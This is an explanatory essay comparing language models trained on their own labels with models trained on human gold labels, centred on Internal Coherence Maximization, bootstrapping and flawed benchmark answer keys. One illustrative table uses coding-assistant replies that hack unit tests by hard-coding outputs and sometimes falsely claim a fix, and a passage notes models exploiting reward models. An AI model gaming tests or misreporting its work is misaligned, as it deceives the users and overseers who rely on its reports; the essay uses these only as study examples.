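# When a Model's Own Judgments Make a Better Training Signal than Human Gold Labels

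## What counts as a gold label, and what it means to beat one

Developers usually train language models on labels, worked answers, or choices between two replies, all supplied by people. In a growing number of experiments, researchers have had the model produce this data itself, and some of the resulting models matched or outperformed models trained on human data. The meaning of such a result depends on where the human data entered training and how good it was.

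### Where labels enter training

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned many facts but can only continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps that usually come next. A problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, illustrates them. Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and shares the rest among five friends, who get eight each. How many pencils are in each box? The friends get 40 pencils in total, so Arnel started with 50, and each box holds 5.

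In few-shot prompting, the developer puts solved problems before Arnel's in the model's input and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. In fine-tuning, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of solved problems, so that it learns to write similar solutions. Either technique can also teach a model to judge solutions. The input is then a problem and a proposed solution, and the output is one word, True or False.

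People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers also collect comparisons. An annotator reads two solutions to Arnel's problem and picks the better. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

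P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a score 2 points higher for A gives about 88%. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers (called rollouts), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The standard method also penalizes the language model for drifting far from the fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. For Arnel's problem, the developer could check whether the answer is 5 instead of using a reward model.

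A model can take a person's place at any of these points. It can judge a proposed solution True or False. It can write the worked solution later used as training text. It can supply the reward, for instance when the developer samples many solutions and rewards those that end in the most common number. Or it can supply the confidence, such as a 90% chance that the answer is 5. A True or False verdict carries only one bit of information, whereas a worked solution may run to hundreds of words, and the answer key constrains only the final answer. We can therefore infer little about the solutions a model writes from a finding about the verdicts it gives.

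### Three meanings of "gold"

A gold label is the answer that a dataset treats as correct. It may come from something anyone can check, such as arithmetic or a proof, from an expert's judgment, or from a majority vote among a few ordinary annotators.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses several kinds of gold label. The paper introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that picks a model's labels for how well they fit with one another, and tested it on several datasets. For GSM8K, the task was to mark solutions right or wrong. The final number can be checked, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also compared the intermediate steps with the dataset's own, so the gold labels depend partly on a model's judgment. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has an answer key that its creators wrote. For Alpaca, the task was to say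 which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Its gold test labels are the majority vote of four people, while the human labels for training came from one annotator per example.

A model can't beat a gold label that is a correct arithmetic answer, but it can beat an expert's label when the expert made a mistake. When the gold label is a majority vote, "accuracy" means predicting what most annotators would pick, and there may be no further fact to be right about. Voting can also improve on single labels without any model. If three annotators each independently pick the correct reply 80% of the time, their majority is correct about 90% of the time, so a single crowd label (the judgment of one ordinary paid annotator) is about ten points less accurate.

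### Four claims, and a puzzle

The most modest claim is that a model trained on self-labels (labels it produced itself) is more accurate than one trained on single crowd labels. Wen and colleagues report this for Alpaca. The result should be unsurprising when the annotators are noisy enough.

A stronger claim is that self-labels match gold labels. In the same paper, models trained on self-labels came within about a point of those trained on gold labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. If that holds up, the model learned little from the gold labels that it could not already do, but it does not show that self-labels are better.

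Some papers report that training on self-produced data beats training on correct gold data on the test the gold data was made for. Others report an advantage on different tasks. These are separate findings, because fine-tuning on gold solutions can raise a model's math score while damaging its other abilities. Self-produced data might do less damage, and so lead to better scores on other tasks even if the math score is lower.

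A model's labels can seem to beat correct gold labels on the gold labels' own test, which is puzzling. Suppose 1,000 proposed solutions have correct verdicts, and we replace those verdicts with a model's, of which 900 are right. The new set has 100 wrong verdicts and adds no correct information. If training on it gives a higher score, the improvement cannot come from more accurate labels. Perhaps some of the gold labels were wrong, the two training runs differed in some other way, or the difference is due to chance.

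Correct worked solutions may also differ in how good they are to learn from. Thousands of different texts lead correctly to five pencils, and the answer key doesn't distinguish among them. But any two fully correct sets of verdicts on the same problems are identical. A self-labelled set of verdicts could therefore beat a fully correct gold set only through its mistakes or through confidence values attached to the labels, and a reader should want strong evidence before believing that it did.

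### How good human labels are

The first explanation to check is that the gold labels were wrong. Crowd labels vary in quality. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models decide whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. That raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called one answer slightly better.

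Voting removes some of this noise. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labeled German TikTok content for hate speech, and an expert then relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 between the expert and individual workers and 0.47 among the workers themselves. This is roughly what we would expect if individuals' labels scatter around a shared answer.

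It also means that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. But suppose each expert independently picks the better report with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 71.4% agreement implies a p of about 83%. A model that always picked the better report would agree with any one expert 83% of the time. That figure is only a rough illustration because real disagreements cluster on hard pairs, but a model could still exceed 71.4%.

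Some of the disagreement may not be error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all PhD students, labelled texts for 14 political-science tasks and gave the same instructions to 13 models and 165 crowd workers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

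The students had no training or joint practice, so a professional coding team would probably do better. Still, when they rewrote the instructions for one task, their own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, which suggests that vague instructions caused more of the disagreement than careless reading did. On "emotive rhetoric", pairs of students agreed on 53% of texts, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips, so it is hard to say what beating a gold label would mean for that task.

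Many answer keys in mathematics and science are less reliable than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions as badly posed and corrected the answer to 1 more, which makes 9%, though their introduction gives 5%. One of the removed questions puts cows into ten stalls and later mentions "the twenty stalls", so no label for it can be correct. The researchers inspected only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the key, so their count is a lower bound.

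Gold labels look less reliable on harder benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. They passed 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. A revision does not necessarily mean the original answer was wrong, but for physics alone, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 questions. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the *HLE-Verified* version of the exam, so some of their apparent errors were due to flaws in the original.

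The most striking revision is to the estimated error rate of FrontierMath, whose problems expert mathematicians write and vet. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, once had a random subsample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By June the figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

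Automatic tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, many in tests that reject working programs. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently, so the rate across all 500 tasks is presumably lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another popular benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

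In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the gold label. A consensus of strong models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Some of the bad labels came from mechanical labelling rules. Others were old mistakes, including some from GSM8K, that later benchmarks had copied.

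### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the right design. Crowd workers, students, an expert and the model Gemma 3 27B all labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The harder of two tasks was to mark the words naming the thing under review and identify its category (such as food or service) and the sentiment towards it. The researchers gave each set of labels to the same group of models, then tested those models on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed and false items, on a scale from 0 to 100.

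| Model learning from the labels | Crowd | Students | Gemma | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 51.29 | 56.83 | 60.65 | 64.01 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 65.46 | 69.33 | 66.24 | 71.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B, few-shot prompting | 58.56 | 62.28 | 65.58 | 63.38 |

T5 and LLaMA do better when trained on expert labels, while Gemma does better with its own. Only Gemma's result concerns self-labels, because Gemma is an outside teacher for the two smaller models, and a gain from its labels would show only that a stronger teacher helps. Gemma's 2.2-point gain over expert labels is not among the differences that the researchers identified as significant, and they suspect that it comes from using the same model to label the data and to learn from it. Gemma also had 30 labelled examples in its prompt while it was labelling. On the easier task, which did not involve marking words, changing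 the source of the labels changed each model's score by less than two points.

This design holds fixed the inputs, their number, the starting model, the prompt and the test. Changing just one of these can reverse a result. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat 512 human-labelled pairs by 6% on average, but the human labels did better when each side had 5,000 pairs. Differences in the inputs can be harder to notice. If a self-training method drops the problems on which the model is unsure, the gold run should use the same reduced set. The prompt matters because a base model can fail a test simply by answering in the wrong format, which almost any training fixes.

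Compute is harder to equalize. Gemma labelled each sentence five times and kept the majority label, and reinforcement learning may sample many rollouts per problem, whereas a gold label requires no sampling. A careful study reports how well the gold-trained model performs with a similar compute budget.

The test has to be independent of both sources of labels. If the same annotators wrote the training labels and the test key, a model trained on their labels learns their habits, including mistakes that the test then counts as correct. Donhauser's expert had helped to produce the original dataset and probably shared some of the test-makers' conventions about where a phrase begins and ends, which would slightly raise the expert labels' score. Leaks between training and test data can favour either source of labels. Land and Bikel found one high-scoring reward model that agreed with 78% of the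 labels they had identified as wrong, against 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether its training data had overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers had tuned it too closely to them.

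## Labels chosen for agreeing with one another

Wen and colleagues designed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) for tasks that people cannot label reliably. A developer supplies a base model, a set of unlabelled examples and a one-line description of the task. The model labels the examples, and the developer then fine-tunes it on those labels or puts them in its prompt. When Llama base models (open models from Meta) labelled one example at a time, with no labelled examples in the prompt, their accuracy was 48% on GSM8K solutions, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA, which is close to guessing. ICM instead has the model label the whole set together, and searches for a set of labels in which the model could predict each one from all the others.

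### Scoring a set of labels

To score a set, hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and note the probability it gives to the hidden one. Do this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is the set's mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and p is the base model's probability. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the best possible total is 0. A label the model gives a 90% chance subtracts 0.11, while one it gives a 10% chance subtracts 2.30, about as much as 22 labels at 90%.

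Suppose the task is to say whether four replies from a coding assistant are honest. In two of them, the assistant has hacked the unit tests (small automatic checks that a program works) by writing the expected outputs into the code. In the other two, the code still fails. Each time, one reply admits the problem and the other claims a real fix. Here are three ways to label them:

| Reply | Labelling 1 | Labelling 2 | Labelling 3 |
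|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the tests and admits it | True | True | True |
| Hacks the tests and claims a fix | False | True | False |
| Fails the tests and admits it | True | False | False |
| Fails the tests and claims a fix | False | False | True |

The probabilities in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is ICM's. Labelling 1 follows honesty. If the model can guess each label from the other three with 90% probability, the total is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. Labelling 3 follows no familiar idea, so the model might give each label only a 30% chance, for a total of −4.82. Labelling 2 follows "passes the tests", which is also a coherent idea, but the word "honest" in the task description should make its labels less probable, say 60% each, for a total of −2.04. So the score favours whichever concept the model most readily connects with the description and the examples. It can't find a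 concept that the model doesn't connect with them, such as a personal preference for poems about the sun.

A set in which every label is True can also score well, since the model soon picks up the pattern and predicts another True. To prevent this, ICM subtracts a penalty I(D) for contradictions. On GSM8K, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct. On Alpaca, each pair of replies yields two claims, that A is better and that B is better, and only one can be True. When the researchers removed the penalty, the Alpaca search almost always gave every example the same label, while results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse.

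The combined score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

and the researchers start with α = 50. That makes the penalty rather weak. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction costs 2 points, and a rise of just 0.04 in the total log probability pays for it. Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing U left many contradictions in place, and they added a separate step to repair them.

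### Searching for the best set

Two of the training sets have 2,560 examples, which allows 2^2560 combinations of True and False labels, so no computer could score them all. ICM instead searches with a method based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The search begins with random labels on eight examples. When it started with no labels, the model's accuracy was again close to random. Starting with a random label on every example, or with guesses the model had made for each example separately, often left the search stuck among bad labels. At each step, ICM picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, given the current labelled set. It strongly favours unlabelled examples that could contradict one already in the set, but it can also return to a labelled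 example and change its label.

ICM then repairs contradictions between labels. Wen and colleagues illustrate this step with sums in the June 2025 version of the paper. The set already contains "5 + 5 = 8 is True" and "3 + 4 = 7 is True", and the model's next label is "5 + 5 = 10 is True". Five plus five can't equal both 8 and 10, so ICM compares two consistent versions of the set. In one, the old claim stays True and the new one becomes False; in the other, those labels are swapped. ICM keeps the version with the higher score. A model that can add should predict the labels in the correct version more easily, because they all follow from arithmetic. Without this step, the search might throw out a correct label because it clashed with an earlier mistake.

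Finally, ICM decides whether to keep the change. If U has gone up, it does. If U has changed by some amount Δ that is zero or negative, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T at step n is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

The temperature falls from 10 at the first step to about 1.3 by step 1,000, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 10 points falls from 37% to 0.04%.

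Each new label adds a term to P(D) that is at best zero, so even a good label lowers U unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. With α at 50, a label to which the model gives a 90% chance lowers U by 5.3 points by itself. The search would accept that drop 59% of the time at step 1 but less than 2% of the time at step 1,000. This is presumably why Wen and colleagues found that a large α can make the search reject too many labels. When progress was slow, they lowered α to 20 or 30, judging only by the search's speed and not by any held-out labels.

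Even when all of ICM's random starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model fell only moderately, because later steps can correct early labels. The amount of computation is a bigger problem. ICM needed between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per label in runs on 128 examples, but each step rescores the examples already in the set. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM also can't use long examples, because many must fit into the model's input at once.

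### What the benchmark results compare

The accuracies below are percentages. The first three rows average three runs.

| Task | Model | ICM labels | Rival labels | Source of the rival labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | Llama 8B | 77.0 | 78.1 | Gold |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | Llama 70B | 90.9 | 92.0 | Gold |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | Llama 70B | 68.0 | 65.5 | One annotator per pair |
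| Blogs: which author is male? | Llama 70B | 79.7 | 80.5 | Gold (authors' own reports) |

ICM's 1.1-point shortfalls on GSM8K and TruthfulQA amount to about 33 of 2,971 test solutions and 11 of 1,000 test answers, respectively. Each score has a standard error of nearly one point from the choice of test items, so these gaps could easily be chance. ICM does seem to need a capable model, however, since Llama 8B did moderately worse on TruthfulQA with its own labels than with gold ones.

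Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the gold labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. If the model is confident about one answer, the rule can then supply the correct labels for the others. So the 90.9% result probably overstates what the model could do without the gold labels.

Wen and colleagues thought their results looked too good to be true. They reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them used separate code to replicate the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the unlabeled copy would still leak the labels if it kept the grouping of answers.

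Another worry is that Llama saw these benchmarks in its original training. One of the researchers' replies is that the base models scored near chance without labelled examples. That's a weak defence, because ICM assumes that a model can do badly in this setting and still know the answers. A model that had memorized GSM8K might also score near chance. The researchers also point out that they turned the questions into True or False judgments, which would make memorized text less directly useful.

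Wen and colleagues also trained on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and ICM labels consistently did better. ICM has no teacher, so a stronger teacher can't explain its results. ICM also beat Llama's chat models by a wide margin, but this is less impressive because the chat models had no labelled examples in their prompts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, that to their knowledge the chat model had no direct training on these tasks.

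Of the four tasks, ICM came out ahead only on Alpaca, which also had the weakest human labels for comparison. Each training label came from a single crowd worker, while the test labels came from a vote of four. The original Alpaca data contains instructions with one answer each, so the human comparisons probably come from a later project. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to Alpaca instructions. They tested 34 workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Even then, a worker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The workers also tended to prefer longer answers.

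If that is the source, the model trained on human labels (65.5%) matched the test key about as often as one more crowd worker would have, and the model trained on ICM labels (68.0%) did slightly better. If each worker independently picks the shared preference with the same probability, 66% agreement between one worker and a vote of four implies that this probability is about 74%. Roughly a quarter of the single human labels would then be wrong, and a model that always picked the shared preference would score about 83% against a vote of four, far above both models.

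ICM's lead of 2.5 points amounts to about 23 of the 933 test items. The researchers' reported spread of 0.7 points for the ICM score covers only differences between training runs. The choice of test items adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to each score. I consider the lead little more than plausible, particularly since Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the Alpaca or blog results with the official code. Training the rival on majority votes as well would have been a harder test.

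On the blog task, the model is given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the man's. Wen and colleagues chose this task because language models are much better at it than people, and they say that improving such predictions was not their aim. The five annotators they hired, all native English speakers with long experience of reading and writing, were right on 60% of 100 test examples (an estimate that could easily be off by five points) and on 53.8% of the 48 training examples.

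The human baseline therefore used a prompt full of labels that were hardly more accurate than coin flips, so the model unsurprisingly did better with its own. The comparison with gold labels, which ICM nearly matched, is more informative. Developers would face the same situation on any task where a model has a skill that its annotators lack. But the blog task is unusually convenient because the bloggers' own reports provide an answer key that doesn't depend on the annotators.

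### Moral judgments and group opinions

Two later projects applied ICM to questions of value. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, took 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four open models they tried. For three of the four, fine-tuning on these labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels.

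On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the human-trained models outperformed the raw ICM labels, but fine-tuning on those labels closed the gap on most tasks. The gains varied widely. For Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense judgments but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

However, Alizadeh and colleagues describe training chat models on the human labels and base models on the ICM labels, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. They also report that ICM cut failures on a test of social bias from 12.0% for base models to 4.1%. A model passes that test by affirming the same human rights for every group of people. Since the desired answer hardly varies, a method that favours predictable labels has an advantage that may have little to do with bias.

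Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to work out what particular groups think. Feng was also one of Wen's co-authors, so this is not a fully independent test. Llama 70B labelled survey questions as, for example, a typical Jordanian or Republican would answer them. The researchers then put these labels in a chat model's prompt and asked it other questions, without any fine-tuning.

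With ICM labels, the chat model matched the most common answer in each country 71.7% of the time, against 71.2% with gold labels. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Gold labels did slightly better on a test of personal style preferences (79.2% against 78.7%) and on open-ended political answers (4.44 against 4.29 on a five-point scale). Most of these differences are tiny, so the two sets of labels performed about equally well for this model.

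ICM labels compare less well with gold labels on smaller models. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models on four datasets, and ICM labels beat gold labels in 8 of the 24 combinations. On the country questions, every model except Llama 70B got only about half to two-thirds of the benefit that gold labels gave. With OLMo-3-7B, the weakest model for this purpose, ICM's examples made the answers worse than no examples at all on three of the four datasets. Results also differed among countries. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

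### A chat assistant trained without human labels

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues moved from classification to a general chat assistant. They needed a new procedure because a single production conversation can take up so much of the model's input that few others fit. They had the base model label every pair of replies once, then split the pairs into several groups. They relabeled each group using a copy of the model fine-tuned on all the other groups. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the most confident one and changed the rest to be consistent with it. They then merged the groups and repeated the process.

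This method keeps ICM's central idea that each label should be predictable from the others, but it drops the U score and the annealing. It also starts with every example already labeled one at a time, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way. The assistant is therefore evidence about a simpler variant of ICM. We can't assume that the benchmark results apply to this variant, or that the assistant's results apply to the original.

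In the January 2026 version of the paper, the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on these labels to make a reward model. They made a second reward model from human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its released models. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant over 250,000 rollouts of reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus.

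The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels learned faster and scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on mathematics and coding. This may be because a careful person can work out the right answer in those two subjects even when the model can't, so human labels can supply information that the model lacks.

This result is more impressive than the Alpaca one because the human labels were much better than a single crowd worker's and, according to the researchers, the production data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's original training text. The weak point is the scoring, since a reward model makes errors and an assistant can score well by matching its preferences. The Opus reward model may have favoured the human-supervised assistant if Anthropic trained the reward model on similar human labels, or the other assistant if the base models of Opus and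 Sonnet have similar biases. A blind comparison by people would have been more convincing, at least for chat.

The June 2025 version made the stronger claim that the assistant trained without human labels was better. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs from the preference data behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used ICM to label 6,000 of them and trained a first reward model on those labels. That model labelled the rest, and they trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while its human-supervised counterpart scored 72.2%. The assistant trained with it won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, this time according to the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

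The winning and losing assistants were both rather weak. Each had only 20,000 rollouts of training, and the released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one. The labels came from the older Claude 3 Haiku, while the assistant was a Claude 3.5 Haiku model, so they weren't strictly self-labels. The researchers called this mismatch an oversight.

Between the two versions, the researchers changed the models, the labelling procedure, the amount of data, the length of training and the judge, so we can't tell which change removed the advantage. The RewardBench results in the January version suggest that it may have been the change of models. Human labels did better than an equal number of self-labels with Claude 4 Sonnet, but self-labels were slightly ahead with the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of the human labels' lead with Sonnet came from two hard parts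 of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models were near chance on these, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%.

The more capable model gained more from human labels, which may seem surprising. Wen and colleagues explain that good human labels can add to what a model already knows, which its own labels can't do, and the stronger model was evidently able to learn from them. They still expect self-labels to work better on tasks where future models outperform human labellers.

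## Why the coherence method works

ICM is fairly elaborate, and much of it may be unnecessary. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of Wen's co-authors, listed five components that could explain its results. ICM starts with random labels in the prompt, feeds the model's own labels back into the prompt, may settle easy examples before hard ones, removes contradictions, and maximizes mutual predictability. The researchers built simpler methods from the first four components and tested them on the same four datasets with the same Llama models.

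### Random labels

The simplest method takes a few examples, randomly labels half of them True and half False, and puts them in the prompt before the test question. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA over a prompt with no examples.

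Random labels contain no information about which answers are correct, so the benefit must come from the rest of the prompt. The examples show the model what kind of thing it has to judge and that it should reply True or False. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had reported that random labels work about as well as gold ones in few-shot prompts. In one variation, the researchers replaced every example with a copy of the test question, each with a random label. These prompts did significantly worse than most others with examples, which suggests that the model benefits from seeing a range of inputs.

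Random labels don't always suffice. On GSM8K, accuracy never exceeded about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with 16 gold-labeled examples. On the blog task, random labels were significantly worse than no examples.

### Bootstrapping and consistency

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own guesses. The model first labels a batch of training examples without seeing any labeled examples in its prompt. The researchers put eight of these guesses, four True and four False, into new prompts, which the model uses to label another batch. They then build a prompt of 128 examples labeled in that second batch, and the model uses it to answer the test questions. Adding more rounds, or more examples in the last round, raised the score by at most a point or two.

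The model's mistakes need not pile up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 60% of the labels are right, and compare two explanations for them: they follow correctness with 40% noise, or they are coin flips. Each right label multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong one by 0.8. Eight labels, five of them right, leave the odds at only about 1.3 to 1. With 128 labels, 77 of them right, the odds are about 14 to 1. A language model presumably doesn't do this calculation, but many poor labels can identify a task that a few can't. Llama may have needed at least two rounds to improve much on GSM8K because its accuracy there was only about 51% without examples, so the guesses that went into the first round were close to coin flips.

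Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the model's most confident guesses, 64 True and 64 False out of each 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two, so labelling the easy examples first does not seem important.

The consistency rule compares the model's scores for several proposed solutions to each GSM8K problem. If the model considers the highest-scoring solution more likely true than false, the rule labels that solution and all others with the same final answer True, and the rest False. Suppose the model gives a correct solution a 90% chance of being true and an incorrect one a 70% chance. Judged separately, both would be labeled True, but the rule labels the incorrect one False. On Alpaca, the rule picks whichever of the two opposite claims about a pair has the higher score.

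The researchers applied these rules only to the training labels, since a developer who later wants to check one answer may have no competing answers to compare it with. On Alpaca and GSM8K, simply making the model's guesses without examples consistent and fine-tuning on them almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels. The method still requires several answers to each question and a person to write the rule.

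To compare methods, Shrivastava and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

share recovered = (accuracy with the method − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − starting accuracy)

On GSM8K, for example, random labels raised accuracy from about 51% to 61%, and gold labels raised it to 68%. Random labels therefore recovered 10 of the 17 points gained with gold labels, or 59%. The ranges below cover GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA.

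| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the random labels appear in the model's prompt while it labels the training examples. The model then trains on the labels it produced rather than on the random ones.

Bootstrapping uses no search and no explicit coherence score, yet it gets nearly all of the benefit of gold labels. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours to label 256 with the same 70B model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) uses bootstrapping instead of ICM because of this difference in speed.

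Wen and colleagues called mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. In a comment on their announcement of the method, the follow-up's mentor later reported being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". A commenter who was also replicating ICM found that consistency and the prompt's word for the concept, such as "truthfulness", mattered much more.

But bootstrapping still relies on mutual predictability. It picks each new label because earlier labels make it probable, which tends to produce a set of labels that predict one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that bootstrapping and ICM approximately maximize closely related measures of coherence. The experiments therefore count against ICM's compute-intensive search more than against the idea of looking for mutually predictable labels.

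### What changes with more data

All the results so far come from small training sets. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 to 2,600 examples per benchmark, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on gold labels rose by roughly 10 points. With self-labels it rose less, and in most cases not at all. In some runs, accuracy fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data.

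The collapse probably comes from how the researchers produced the labels. The model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated weights, so an error it learned early could affect every later batch. Labelling everything once, before any training, avoided the collapse. But with bootstrapping and consistency, a large set labelled this way was still no better than a small one. The researchers did not test ICM at this size, and it might do better.

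Their explanation is that a small training set mostly draws out what the model already knows, while a large set of gold labels also teaches it something new. Self-labels can only draw out existing knowledge, because that is where they come from. If so, self-labels match gold labels at a few thousand examples but may well fall short at tens of thousands. The reward models built from Claude 4 Sonnet fit this pattern, since 5,000 good human labels beat 5,000 self-labels but 512 human labels did not.

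Accuracy alone can't distinguish drawing out a skill from teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that might. It uses the model's loss on a label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In base 2, a label that the model gave a 50% chance costs one bit. The excess description length (EDL) is

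EDL = Σᵢ (loss on label i just before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

where n is the number of training labels. Imagine two models that start at 1 bit per label and end at 0.2 bits after 2,000 labels. One already has the skill and drops to 0.2 after ten labels, so its EDL is 10 × 0.8, or 8 bits. The other has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily over the whole run. Its average excess is 0.4 bits, so its EDL is 800 bits. The two models have the same starting and final loss, but one absorbed a hundred times as much information from its labels.

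A few labels can be enough for a model that has the skill because they only need to show it which task to do. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" might all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One labeled example may show which kind of response the developer wants, but it doesn't teach the model to add. They also warn that a model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned the answer format.

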